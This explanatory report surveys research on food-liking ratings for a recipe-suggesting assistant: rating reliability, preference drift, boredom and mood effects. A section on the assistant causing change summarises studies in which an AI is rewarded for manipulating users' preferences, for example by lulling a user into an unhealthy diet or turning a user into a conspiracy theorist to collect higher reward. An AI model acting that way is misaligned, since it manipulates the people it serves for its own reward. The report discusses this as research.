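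A follow-up question can separate some of these cases. Lam, King and colleagues, in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, gave 90 people two kinds of potato chip and two fruit drinks. In two of the three procedures, they asked anyone without a preference to try to tell the samples apart, and some succeeded. So "no preference" sometimes means indifference between two things a person can tell apart.

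Lam and colleagues also found that even people who chose consistently within one procedure were inconsistent across procedures. The group as a whole, however, preferred the sweeter drink and the saltier chips every time. The samples were very similar (the drinks contained 8 and 7 percent sugar), and the researchers concluded that studying differences this small requires combining many people's answers.

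With a single user, the test has to rely on more repeats instead. A person choosing at random between two dishes will pick the same one twice in a row half the time, four times in a row one time in eight, and six times in a row one time in 32, so it takes six identical choices to rule out guessing at the usual 5 percent level. Few people would put up with that for a single pair of dishes, so an assistant has to combine weak evidence from many different pairs.

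### How closely ratings repeat

Test-retest reliability is how closely judgments of the same items agree when the same people judge them again. Researchers often measure it with an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between people:

r = stable variance / (stable variance + error variance).

Averaging several ratings from each person leaves the stable variance alone. If the errors are independent, it divides the error variance by the number of ratings, k. Setting the total variance to 1 makes the stable part r and the error part 1 − r, so the reliability of the average is

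r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several ratings. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.65, the average of two has a reliability of 1.3/1.65, or about 0.79, and the average of four about 0.88. Reaching 0.95 would take eleven ratings.

A reliability of 0.65 is realistic for food. In *Assessing Food Liking*, Wanich, Sayompark and colleagues (2018) had 70 Australian and Thai students taste and rate ten products twice, a week apart. Reliability ranged from 0.55 for butter to 0.85 for broccoli, which covers most of the range Cheung and colleagues found for sweetened drinks. A questionnaire about foods the students did not taste was less reliable, at 0.41 to 0.75. This may be because "vegetable soup" can bring different soups to mind on different days, while the soup in the laboratory stayed the same.

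The questionnaire predicted the tasting results well for broccoli, with an agreement of 0.82, but poorly for apples. The agreement between liking apples in general and liking the apple puree that the students tasted was only 0.22. If an assistant asks new users to tick their favourite ingredients, some of their answers will probably be similarly poor predictors of what they like when they eat it.

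Reliability figures like these describe how well ratings distinguish one person from another, but an assistant with one user needs to distinguish one dish from another, so the size of the error matters more. Potato chips had a reliability of only 0.59 in this experiment, much lower than broccoli, yet the published figures imply that students rated the chips more consistently. A student's rating was typically off by about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale for chips and about 1.0 for broccoli. Broccoli had the higher reliability because people disagree about it so much that a one-point error is small compared with the differences between them. Across the ten products, the typical error ranged from about 0.7 to 1.4 points.

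By the same arithmetic, the woman's ratings can become less reliable for telling dishes apart as the assistant gets better at choosing dishes she enjoys. Suppose her ratings have a typical error of 1 point and her liking for the suggested dishes has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single rating then has a reliability of 0.69. As the assistant learns to suggest only dishes she enjoys, the standard deviation might shrink to 0.7, and the reliability would fall to 0.33 even though her ratings were as accurate as before. The assistant would then need four ratings of each dish to raise the reliability to about 0.66.

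Combining ratings of different foods also raises reliability, though it changes what the result measures. Carbonneau, Bradette-Laplante and colleagues (2017), in *Development and Validation of the Food Liking Questionnaire in a French-Canadian Population*, calculated one average from each person's answers for 12 savoury foods and another from the answers for 20 sweet foods. When 139 people answered again about six weeks later, the reliabilities of these averages were 0.84 and 0.86. The sweet-food average reliably measures whether someone likes sweet foods in general, but it can't show whether she likes a particular one, such as doughnuts.

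How much of a product someone consumes can also matter. In *The stability of self-reported emotional response and liking of beer in context*, Nijman, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate a lager for liking and for ten emotional responses, such as "content", "curious" and "underwhelmed". Participants rated it after one sip, half a glass and a full 284-millilitre glass, both in a student bar and in a computer room with dividers between the desks. Sixty-two of them repeated both sessions a week or two later.

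Averaged over all the questions and both places, reliability was 0.68 after a full glass and 0.60 after a sip. These figures are for the average of two ratings, and running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards gives roughly 0.52 and 0.43 for a single rating. The improvement was mostly in the emotion ratings. The reliability of liking in the bar was almost the same after a sip (0.61) as after a full glass (0.62), although in the computer room it rose from 0.69 after a sip to 0.76 after a full glass. This modestly supports asking about a recipe after the user has eaten the meal, when she has more to go on than a first impression. The noisy bar did not make people's answers less repeatable overall, which is encouraging for assistants that collect ratings in kitchens.

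Repeatability has limited value as a test. Nijman and colleagues cite an argument by Köster and others that it is a poor way to judge a method, because people's first preferences are poor predictors of their later food choices. A lasting change in taste between two ratings also lowers their correlation, even if both ratings were accurate. And a user who gives every dish a 7 is perfectly consistent, but her ratings don't show the assistant which dishes she prefers.

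### Checking one answer against another

Researchers can also look for contradictions within a single session. Sipos, Ágoston and colleagues (2023), in *How to measure consumer's inconsistency in sensory testing?*, asked 100 people to judge ten biscuits, nine of which contained bee pollen. Participants rated how much they liked each of nine attributes, such as sweetness and hardness, on the nine-point scale. They also rated each attribute's strength on a "just about right" scale, from −2 (not nearly enough) through 0 (just about right) to +2 (far too much). Someone who likes a biscuit's sweetness extremely should not also call it far too sweet.

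The researchers gave each person a score based on Kendall's tau-c, a correlation for rankings that contain many ties. For each pair of a person's judgments, the calculation checks whether the one with higher liking is closer to "just about right".

- D is the number of comparisons in which it is closer, as one would expect.
- C is the number in which it is further away.
- Comparisons with a tie on either scale count towards neither.

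With n judgments and m possible distances from "just about right" (three here: 0, 1 and 2), the score is

τ = 2m(C − D) / (n²(m − 1)).

For example, a person might like one biscuit's sweetness extremely (9) and call it just right (0), feel neutral about a second (5) and find it slightly too sweet (+1), and extremely dislike a third (1) and find it not nearly sweet enough (−2). In all three pairs, the sweetness the person likes more is also closer to just right, as expected, so C is 0, D is 3 and τ = 6 × (−3)/(9 × 2) = −1, which is perfect consistency. Random answers would give an average τ of zero.

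The 100 scores ran from −0.73 to 0.08. Sipos and colleagues labelled 12 people inconsistent because their scores were not significantly below zero. Leaving them out hardly changed the relationship between liking the taste and liking the biscuit overall. As a group, people were least consistent about the smell and taste of margarine, probably because they found those hard to judge. That suggests a developer should check whether a question is confusing before deciding that the user is inconsistent.

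The method suits a personal assistant because it produces a score for one person without repeating any item. The assistant could ask how much she liked a curry and whether it was too hot, too mild or about right. But Sipos and colleagues had 90 pairs of answers from each person, and a low score can reflect mild opinions rather than unreliable ones. The most "inconsistent" taster answered "neither like nor dislike" together with "just about right" 29 times, which is a reasonable response to the smell of margarine in a biscuit. The people labelled inconsistent also used a narrower range of both scales, which produces more ties and moves the score towards zero. Someone who called everything just about right would score exactly zero, however carefully she had rated her liking.

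### Ratings of AI answers

Ghafouri and colleagues apply similar checks to the human ratings that developers use to train language models. They sort the ratings into four types. The table illustrates these with cases where one person rated the same exchange more than once on a hundred-point scale.

| Type | What produces the rating | How to test for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | Ask for the same rating again later | A routine greeting: 10, 50 and 100 |
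| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Change the wording and see whether the rating moves | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the item or the question | Look for ratings that make no sense, and ask people how they understood the task | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 |
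| Genuine preference | The person holds a real view, which may not be fully settled | See whether it survives time and rewording, fits related views and predicts choices | A reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection: 63 and 85 |

The researchers would train on genuine preferences, exclude non-attitudes or give them little weight, improve the questions that lead people to construct preferences, and repair tasks that produce artefacts. They accept that someone who picks one answer in 75 percent of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. They object to the usual models because a user who chooses at random and a user who is torn between two good reasons can both end up at 50 percent. If the torn user is the woman who likes the risotto for guests and the lentils for a weeknight, an assistant can predict her choices by asking about the occasion.

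Repetition can't detect every artefact. If someone takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant "supportive", she may answer the wrong question consistently. When Carbonneau and colleagues tried out their questionnaire, some people rated how often they ate each food instead of how much they liked it, and the researchers noticed only because they had asked for comments.

The boundary between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is also less firm than the table suggests. Both kinds of rating change when people rate the same content again. Ghafouri and colleagues tell them apart by judging whether the content gives people anything to have a preference about, so their result that every inconsistent rating of generic content was a non-attitude follows almost directly from the definition.

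Their main figures come from two datasets. In the PRISM conversations, they paired similar prompts rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56 percent of their pairs, but only 20 percent of all 683 pairs were inconsistent. Both figures can be true if the more consistent annotators supplied most of the pairs. For example, three annotators who were inconsistent on 1 of 2 pairs, 2 of 3 and 2 of 20 would have a median rate of 50 percent and an overall rate of 20 percent. But rates based on two or three pairs are very unreliable, so the 56 percent is weak evidence of how often a typical person is inconsistent.

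Ghafouri and colleagues put the average gap across all the pairs at 23.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. If four-fifths of the pairs differed by less than 15, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 on average. But the average gap was 35 among the inconsistent pairs whose prompt, reply and model were identical.

The researchers paired prompts with similar wording, but people were rating the replies. Someone who asks the same question twice and gets a good answer and then a bad one should give different ratings. Only 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved exactly the same prompt, reply and model. Those 44 are good evidence that people sometimes contradict themselves, but they can't show how often, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 (57 percent) as non-attitudes, but that doesn't measure the share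 of non-attitudes among all ratings.

The 15-point threshold is also too low to rule out ordinary noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say that it is about one standard deviation of the changes in an annotator's scores, and they take this to mean that larger gaps are more than ordinary noise. But noise with a bell-shaped distribution exceeds one standard deviation about 32 percent of the time. On a hundred-point scale, the broccoli ratings would have changed by more than 15 points from one week to the next between a quarter and two-fifths of the time, and that would not be a reason to conclude that the students had no real opinion of broccoli.

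The evidence on wording is stronger, because the researchers read the prompts and judged which ones meant the same thing. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. On three pairs of requests with the same meaning, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. The researchers treat this as a constructed preference, although a slip or a misreading could also explain a rating of 0.

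Ghafouri and colleagues then removed the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, and the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators had rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, but they weren't necessarily right. Someone who gives every worrying request 100 will look very consistent because similar requests get the same score, while someone who uses the middle of the scale can vary in both directions. That alone could make strict raters look more reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that such filtering produces a better reward model.

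They answer some other objections more convincingly. People who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, so carelessness cannot be the whole explanation. Checking also need not be expensive, because repeating a small share of the items already provides useful information.

An assistant could do this for one user by asking for a new rating whenever she cooks a dish again. Suppose she re-rates five dishes and her ratings change by 0, 1, −1, 2 and 0 points. The squares of these changes add up to 6. Dividing that by twice the number of dishes gives 0.6, and the square root, about 0.8 points, is the typical error in one of her ratings, including the effect of her mood on different evenings. With only five repeats, this estimate could easily be off by 30 percent, so it makes sense to blend it with the figure for other users before deciding how much weight her ratings should carry in training.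 Timing the repeats is harder, because she may remember her earlier rating and repeat it if asked within days, but her taste may have changed if the assistant waits for months.

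## How liking changes with repeated exposure

A person may rate the same dish differently the second time because her ratings contain error or because her liking for it has changed. Liking changes on at least three time scales. People tire of a food while eating it, they grow bored with it or used to it over days and weeks, and their tastes can change permanently over months. An assistant has to tell these apart, because someone who is tired of stew tonight may still want it next week.

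### Within a meal, over days and over months

Sensory-specific satiety is the decline in a food's pleasantness as a person eats it, relative to foods they haven't eaten. Wilkinson and Brunstrom (2016), in *Sensory specific satiety*, let women eat as much as they wanted of one food, such as crisps or cake, for lunch. Forty of them also rated three other foods that they had only tasted. By the end of the meal, their pleasantness ratings had fallen by 24.7 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line for the food they had eaten and by 3.8 for the others. Earlier researchers had found sensory-specific satiety even in people with amnesia, so it doesn't depend on remembering the meal.

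A fall of 24.7 millimetres equals about two points on the nine-point scale. If the woman with the recipe assistant rates some dishes after the first bite and others after clearing her plate, her ratings could differ by two points for dishes she likes equally. The assistant should always ask for ratings at the same stage of the meal.

Over days, boredom lowers liking and familiarity raises it. People often like strong flavours at first and then like them less. *How we learn to like* describes experiments in which people initially preferred strong iced tea to weak but shifted towards the weak tea after drinking both repeatedly. It also describes a fall in liking for sodas that was largest for the sweetest one. Liking for a single food can also rise and then fall. In *Optimising Repeated Exposure*, kindergarten children who received daikon, a white radish, once or twice a week came to like it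 faster than those who received it less often, but the gains levelled off and had partly reversed by the seventh serving.

*Replacement of Meat with Non-Meat Protein Sources* describes a ten-week Dutch experiment with chicken, tofu and the meat substitute Quorn. Participants liked chicken best at the start. Most of those who ate chicken then grew bored with it, while most of those who ate tofu came to like it more. By the end, the three foods' liking scores no longer differed. A single tasting on the first day would have identified the favourite but not shown that its lead would disappear.

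Some changes in liking last much longer. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* reports on 49 German infants who were given a vegetable they liked and one they disliked on alternate days. After eight servings, they ate as much of the disliked vegetable as of the liked one. In a follow-up at nine months, 63 percent of the once-disliked vegetables counted as liked.

Adults' preferences can shift after events in their lives. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect. After 17.5 percent of the events that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

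Some of that movement must be error. Participants also re-rated preferences linked to events that were delayed or cancelled, but the researchers left those events out of this calculation, so the 17.5 percent doesn't show how much ratings would have moved without the events. If each rating were typically off by one point and nobody's preferences changed, about 7 percent of events would still meet this criterion. Lowering the threshold from three points to one raises the share to 69.6 percent, but errors of that size alone could produce that result.

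### Five patterns in repeated ratings

In *Dealing with Consumer Differences in Liking during Repeated Exposure to Food* (2014), Dalenberg, Nanetti and colleagues asked 45 male students to taste drinks on six consecutive days. Twenty-two tried six milk-based drinks made for patients who need extra nutrition, and 23 tried eight fruit and yogurt drinks from Dutch supermarkets. The students drank up to 100 millilitres of each drink from unlabelled cups and rated its pleasantness from 1 to 7.

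This produced 316 histories, each containing one person's six ratings of one drink. The researchers sorted them with k-means clustering, which finds a chosen number of typical histories and assigns each real history to the typical one it most resembles. They then clustered data from an earlier experiment, in which 53 people ate four snacks on five days and rated them on a ten-centimetre line. Each dataset produced five patterns, but the two sets differed slightly.

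| Pattern | Drinks: start (1 to 7) | Drinks: change per day | Snacks: start (0 to 10) | Snacks: change per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable dislike | 1.49 | +0.01 | 1.57 | −0.10 |
| Rise from dislike | 2.84 | +0.34 | 2.57 | +0.25 |
| Decline from just below the middle | 3.59 | −0.12 | none | none |
| Decline from liking | 5.18 | −0.11 | 6.56 | −0.58 |
| Stable moderate liking | none | none | 6.68 | −0.05 |
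| Stable strong liking | 5.91 | −0.01 | 8.42 | +0.01 |

The changes in the stable rows don't differ significantly from zero. For the drinks, liking rose by about 1.7 points between the first day and the sixth in the rising group, and fell by about 0.6 in the two declining groups.

These movements cancel out in the group average. For the drinks, weighting each pattern by its number of histories gives an average change of about −0.02 points a day. An analyst who saw only that figure would conclude that liking had not changed, although 59 percent of the histories followed rising or falling patterns.

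Averages can also misrepresent how much people like something. Average liking for a wholemeal biscuit with chocolate started near neutral and rose, but the clustering showed that the rise came from people who disliked the biscuit at first and disliked it less by the end. For an orange and cinnamon yogurt drink, 41 percent of tasters fell into the two liking patterns and 50 percent into the two lowest ones, so the average described few of them.

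The researchers chose five groups partly by judgment. Statistical criteria supported anything from two to six, and they settled on five because fewer groups didn't show the changes over time that they expected. They also tested the slopes on the same ratings that had defined the groups. Some histories probably landed in the rising group because their random errors happened to rise, so the tests overstate the slopes' significance. Differences in overall level accounted for 76 percent of the variation among the drink histories, and rising or falling accounted for only 7 percent. Over a single week, an assistant would therefore gain far more from learning how much a person likes something than from tracking changes in her liking.

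Dalenberg and colleagues cite Lévy and Köster, who argued that one rating is often a poor guide to later liking and that three days of exposure can considerably change people's final choices. In the drinks and snacks data, some patterns still changed noticeably between the third and fourth days, so Dalenberg and colleagues recommend testing for at least four days. Few people will cook the same dish four days in a row, but an assistant can treat the first rating of a new dish as provisional.

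### Telling drift from error

Drift is a lasting change in what a person likes. The simplest way to distinguish it from error is to wait for the next rating, because error tends to reverse. If the woman rates a stew 8, 8, 5, 8, 8, the 5 was probably error or a bad evening. If she rates it 8, 8, 5, 5, 5, her taste has probably changed. But boredom can also produce the second sequence if she ate all five stews within two weeks, in which case a month without stew might return her rating to 8.

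Looking only at dishes with extreme first ratings would be misleading. Some dishes she first rated 2 are ones she would usually rate 4, so their ratings will tend to rise next time even if her liking stays the same. This is called regression to the mean, and Dalenberg and colleagues clustered whole rating histories partly to avoid it.

With more ratings, an assistant can tell drift from error by comparing how much ratings of the same dish differ over short and long intervals. Error makes two ratings differ by the same amount on average whether they are a day or a year apart, but drift makes distant ratings differ more. Suppose each rating's error has a variance of 1 and drift adds a variance of 0.1 per session. The squared difference between two ratings then averages 2 + 0.1 = 2.1 for consecutive sessions and 2 + 2 = 4 for sessions twenty apart.

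*WASP* (2026) makes a similar comparison with people's writing. Product reviews or research abstracts by the same person grew less alike as the time between them increased. A person's most recent text was the most useful for predicting their writing, and in one of the two datasets their oldest text was hardly more useful than a stranger's. This shows that what people write about changes, but it is weaker evidence about what they like, because someone who reviews a kettle one year and a tent the next may still have the same tastes.

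### How far one new rating should move the estimate

The standard simple model of drift is a random walk, in which liking takes a small random step between sessions:

u(t) = u(t − 1) + w(t)

y(t) = u(t) + e(t)

Here liking is in rating points, and the equations leave out mood, the relationship and the person's use of the scale. The steps w have variance q and the errors e have variance σ². After each rating, the assistant moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

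new estimate = old estimate + K × (rating − old estimate).

It calculates the weight K as follows.

1. Add q to the variance of the old estimate, because liking may have moved since the last session. Call the result P.
2. Set K = P / (P + σ²), so that a less certain estimate moves further.
3. After the update, set the variance of the new estimate to (1 − K) × P.

Suppose that before the first rating the assistant knows only that the woman's liking for dishes has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so P starts at 2.25. With σ² = 1, the first rating gets a weight of 2.25/3.25, or 0.69. With q = 0.1, the next three ratings get weights of 0.44, 0.35 and 0.31, and the weight eventually settles at 0.27. If the estimate is then 7 and she gives the dish a 4, the estimate falls to about 6.2. With q = 0.01, the weight settles at about 0.10, and the same rating lowers the estimate only to 6.7. The final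 weight K satisfies K² / (1 − K) = q/σ², so it depends only on how large drift is relative to error.

Choosing the wrong q does harm in either direction:

| | Assumed drift variance 0.1 | Assumed drift variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Final weight on a new rating | 27% | 10% |
| Further ratings before an old one loses half its influence | about 2 | about 7 |
| Typical error of the estimate if her liking never changes | 0.40 points | 0.22 points |
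| Error left five ratings after her liking drops by 3 points | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

If the assistant assumes that a person's taste drifts faster than it does, its estimate of how much she likes a dish will keep moving even when her taste is steady. A bad day that takes 2 points off one rating will lower the estimate by about half a point. Assuming too little drift makes the assistant keep recommending a dish long after she has stopped liking it. A few ratings from one person aren't enough to determine the right value, so an assistant would have to start from the drift it finds in other users.

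A random walk is also a poor model of boredom, because it treats every fall in liking as permanent until new ratings reverse it. An assistant that stopped suggesting lentils after three lentil meals in one week would never collect those ratings. A better model would add a temporary term that falls each time she eats lentils and recovers while she eats other things.

### Following a user's changes in AI systems

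Developers of AI assistants that remember their users face the same trade-off. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) tested several kinds of memory on simulated conversations. Some conversations contained a real change of preference, and others contained only sarcasm, typing errors or weak hints of a change. A memory that favoured recent remarks followed 85.7 percent of the real changes but adopted 41.2 percent of the false ones. A static summary of the user followed 62.8 percent of the real changes and adopted 25.4 percent of the false ones.

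The researchers' own system followed 83.5 percent and adopted only 8.9 percent. It can store a doubtful claim without acting on it and delete it after about 14 days unless something corroborates it. It can also ask the user, up to about once in twelve interactions. It keeps stable, contextual and transient preferences in separate layers, where confidence halves in about 69 days, 7 days and 1.4 days respectively unless new evidence arrives. These results are encouraging, but the researchers trained the system on episodes from the same generator that produced the test, and real users may change their minds in less tidy ways.

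Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, also separate the needs of one conversation from long-term preferences. Their system keeps several written hypotheses about the user, such as "prefers concise answers", each with a weight. When a conversation ends, it updates the long-term weights:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × weight from this conversation.

This is the random-walk update with α in place of K. The formula for α is (1 − e^(−n)) × √(1 − H), where n is the number of informative turns and H runs from 0, when one hypothesis has all the weight, to 1, when all are equally likely. Three informative turns with H = 0.5 give an α of 0.67. Unlike K, α doesn't shrink as evidence about the user accumulates, so one clear conversation can outweigh months of earlier ones. Topic labels limit where the result applies. After 20 turns, the system predicted 61 percent of users' choices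 in the PRISM data, compared with 54 percent for the best alternative.

Language models often make the opposite error and answer according to preferences the user has outgrown. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, whose preferences changed after events such as a new job. The conversation about the event didn't state the new preference. Models then chose among five replies, and the best of 25 models scored 52.8 percent. When a preference had changed, one of the four wrong replies suited the old preference. Models picked that reply in 29.2 percent of their errors on these questions, slightly more than the 25 percent expected if errors were spread evenly. All 25 models showed this excess.

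Two newer models became more accurate when the user stated the change in one added sentence, GPT-6 Astra by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 11. Giving them only the relevant conversations didn't help. An assistant may therefore learn more by asking a newly retired user whether she still wants quick recipes than by searching her old messages.

### When the assistant causes the change

An assistant that chooses someone's dinners also influences what she gets used to and tires of. Suppose it suggests tofu every week and her rating rises from 4 to 7. She may have come to like tofu because of the assistant's suggestions, or because she moved in with a vegetarian. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the random-walk update tracks them equally well.

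Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* how training can reward an AI system for causing such changes. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food, but later asks it for fast food. If developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It then soothes her until she is content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

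Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model lets a system's actions change the preferences of the person who evaluates them. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure earns a reward of −100 because he dislikes it, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure earns +100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur does best by influencing him. If the system instead judges everything by his initial preferences, and Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that it often ruled out doing anything.

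Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that how well a system satisfies a user's expressed preferences can't show whether it respected her or shaped her. They propose comparing how much a person changes with how much she would have changed under a baseline system. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, but randomly assigning people to the two systems allows the comparison between groups.

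In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned participants to discuss an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1 percent of those assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those assigned to a person. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, the share who would choose AI for personal matters rose from 31.6 to 43.2 percent among those assigned personal topics. Among those assigned non-personal topics, it went from 20.2 to 19.0 percent.

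Using an AI system can change whether people say they want to use it again. This may be because they learned something, not because they were manipulated. Participants in the five-minute experiments also found the AI more supportive than they had expected, and someone who tries tofu and enjoys it has learned something about her own taste. Evidence about longer-term effects is limited. *Tailored to you* (2026) notes that earlier research on personalised language models either covered short periods or didn't distinguish between methods of personalisation.

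A recipe assistant could run a small experiment by taking ten dishes that the woman rates about equally, picking five at random to suggest often, and asking her to rate all ten again two months later. If her ratings changed only for those five, the suggestions would be the likely cause. But eating more tofu may also change how much she likes tempeh, which would make the comparison less reliable. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a similar problem in experiments on language models, where one response can affect what the user does at later steps. Even if the suggestions did change her taste, the ratings wouldn't show whether she had wanted that, so the assistant could ask her beforehand whether she would like to learn to enjoy tofu.

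## When a rating reflects the person's mood

In the rating equation, the mood term m(t) subtracts the same number of points from every rating a person gives on a bad day. Experiments with desserts and soups suggest that a real mood can instead lower one food's rating while leaving another's unchanged or even raising it.

### Ice cream after hockey games

Corinna Noel and Robin Dando, food scientists at Cornell University, had trouble producing genuine emotions in a laboratory, so they went to the university's ice hockey rink. They approached fans just after games in the 2013–14 season, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Winning Really Does Taste Sweet, Because Emotions Change Taste Perception*. The magazine WellBeing reports that the team won four of the eight games, lost three and tied one.

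The researchers first asked how satisfied each fan was with the result, since someone who expected an easy win might be unhappy with a scrappy one. Every fan then tasted the same two desserts, a salted caramel pretzel ice cream that almost everyone liked and a lemon-lime sorbet that people thought was just OK. The fans rated how much they liked each one and how sweet, sour, salty, bitter and savoury it tasted.

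Smithsonian Magazine reports 550 fans, while Mental Floss' *Why You Reach for Sweets When You're Sad* reports 509. The difference may be due to incomplete surveys. Dando says in WOSU's *Just How Sweet Is The Taste Of Victory?* that he and Noel had to exclude quite a few of them.

Fans liked the sorbet more after wins and less after losses, but their liking for the ice cream changed much less. They also tasted more sweetness when they were happy and more sourness when they were unhappy, and the added sourness would hurt a lemon-lime sorbet more than caramel ice cream. Dando says that fans assumed the recipes changed slightly from game to game. If so, they mistook a change in themselves for a change in the dessert, and an assistant can't count on users to allow for their own moods.

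Mood may have affected the ice cream ratings more than the results suggest. If many fans liked the ice cream enough to rate it near the top of the scale, a small fall in their enjoyment might not have shown. Noel and Dando also did not decide who felt happy and who felt sad, and the fans who stay to eat ice cream after a defeat may differ from those who go home.

### Soup under stress

Kaneko, Brouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Emotional State During Tasting Affects Emotional Experience Differently and Robustly*, assigned moods at random. They told 34 people they would receive a bonus, which turned out to be five euros. They told 35 others they would have to sing a song aloud after the tasting, in front of a stranger posing as the next participant. While they waited, everyone took a sip of a familiar vegetable soup and a sip of sumashi, a clear Japanese soup none of them had tasted before,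 and rated how pleasant each was on a nine-point scale.

The bonus group found the two soups about equally pleasant, but the stressed group clearly preferred the vegetable soup. Compared with the bonus group, the stressed group liked the vegetable soup more and the Japanese soup less, so stress did not lower the ratings overall. The amount people sipped and the number of cups they wanted to take home followed the same pattern. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that a familiar taste is comforting under stress, while an unfamiliar one may seem threatening.

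The hockey result might reflect only a change in how fans used the scale, since a lower starting point combined with bigger steps could lower the sorbet's rating and leave the ice cream's unchanged. A change in scale use can't explain the soup result, because two soups that people like equally get equal ratings whatever the offset a and the gain b. So if the stress caused the difference between the soups' ratings, it did so by changing how much people liked the soups.

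A week later, with no bonus and no singing, the participants rated the soups from memory and then tasted them again. The difference between the groups remained both times. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that a first taste under stress can put people off a new food for at least a week, and they advise against introducing new products to people who are likely to be stressed, such as hospital patients.

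Nobody rated the soups before the announcement about the bonus or the song, so the stressed group may have happened to contain more people who already disliked Japanese soup. That would also explain the persistence, since they would still have disliked it a week later. Random assignment makes a large imbalance unlikely, but the significance test appears to count each person's three sessions as separate evidence about which soup they prefer, so the published p-value of less than 0.001 makes the result look more surprising than it is.

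### Film clips

*Oral Perceptions of Fat and Taste Stimuli Are Modulated by Affect* (Platte, Herbert and colleagues, 2013) tested whether mood changes the sensation of taste. Eighty people watched a sad clip (a boy watching his boxer father die), a happy one (a couple reuniting) and a neutral one (about copper processing). After each clip they rated the strength of sweet, sour, bitter, savoury and fatty samples at several concentrations.

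Across the whole group, mood changed only the sour ratings, which rose after both the happy and the sad clip. The sad clip's result is therefore consistent with the hockey study, but the happy clip's result is not. Platte and colleagues suspect that emotional arousal of either kind makes sour tastes stronger, though it is unclear why it wouldn't affect other tastes. The moods were also mild, with the happy clip raising positive feelings by only about 3 points on a questionnaire that runs from 10 to 50.

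The half of the group with higher depression scores, nearly all still well within the healthy range, rated samples with more fat as fattier after the neutral clip. After the happy and sad clips, their ratings were about the same regardless of fat content. This was one of many comparisons and needs repeating. If it holds up, a mood can make a person worse at telling items apart, and correcting her ratings later can't restore a distinction she never noticed.

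How strong a drink tastes is different from how much a person likes it, since a sourer lemonade may be better or worse. Other film-clip experiments measured pleasantness. Spence (2021), in *What is the link between personality and food behavior?*, cites two in which a joyful clip made food or drink taste more pleasant, one with chocolate and the other with a sweet drink, which was compared with the same drink after a sad clip. But Kaneko and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave a drink they generally liked lower ratings during relaxing clips than during neutral ones. So an assistant can't assume that a good mood always raises ratings.

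### Why subtracting a daily average falls short

The obvious correction is to measure how far a day's ratings fall below the person's usual level and add the difference back. The table shows this correction applied to invented ratings that follow the patterns in the dessert and soup studies.

| | Ordinary evening | Bad evening | Bad evening, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 8 | 8 | 9 |
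| Sorbet | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Familiar soup | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| New soup | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The average for the two desserts falls from 7 to 6, so the correction adds one point to each. This brings the sorbet closer to its usual 6, but the ice cream, which was accurate before, is now a point too high. The gap between the desserts stays at 4 points instead of returning to 2. The average for the soups doesn't change, so the correction leaves both ratings a point off.

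Mood can also reverse the order of two ratings. If the woman with the recipe assistant usually rated the new soup 7.5 and the familiar one 7, the same changes would leave them at 6.5 and 8 on a bad evening. Asking her to compare the soups at one sitting wouldn't help, because a comparison cancels only the part of the mood's effect that is the same for both.

A daily correction is still worth making if most of a mood's effect is the same for everything she rates. It removes only part of the effect, and it works best on dishes similar to those used to calculate it.

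### Using an anchor item

An anchor item is a familiar item that a person rates repeatedly, so that a shift in its rating reveals a change in the person or the occasion. Suppose the woman eats the same porridge every day and usually rates it 7. One day she rates it 5, and that evening she also gives a new stew a 5. If her mood caused the whole two-point drop in the porridge rating, the stew deserves a 7. But her ratings also vary at random, so part of the drop is probably error.

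Shrinkage, which means pulling an estimate based on little data towards an average, settles how much of the gap to remove. Here the average is zero, her ordinary mood. If her mood term has a variance of τ² and the random error in one rating has a variance of σ², the best estimate is

mood term = gap × τ² / (τ² + σ²).

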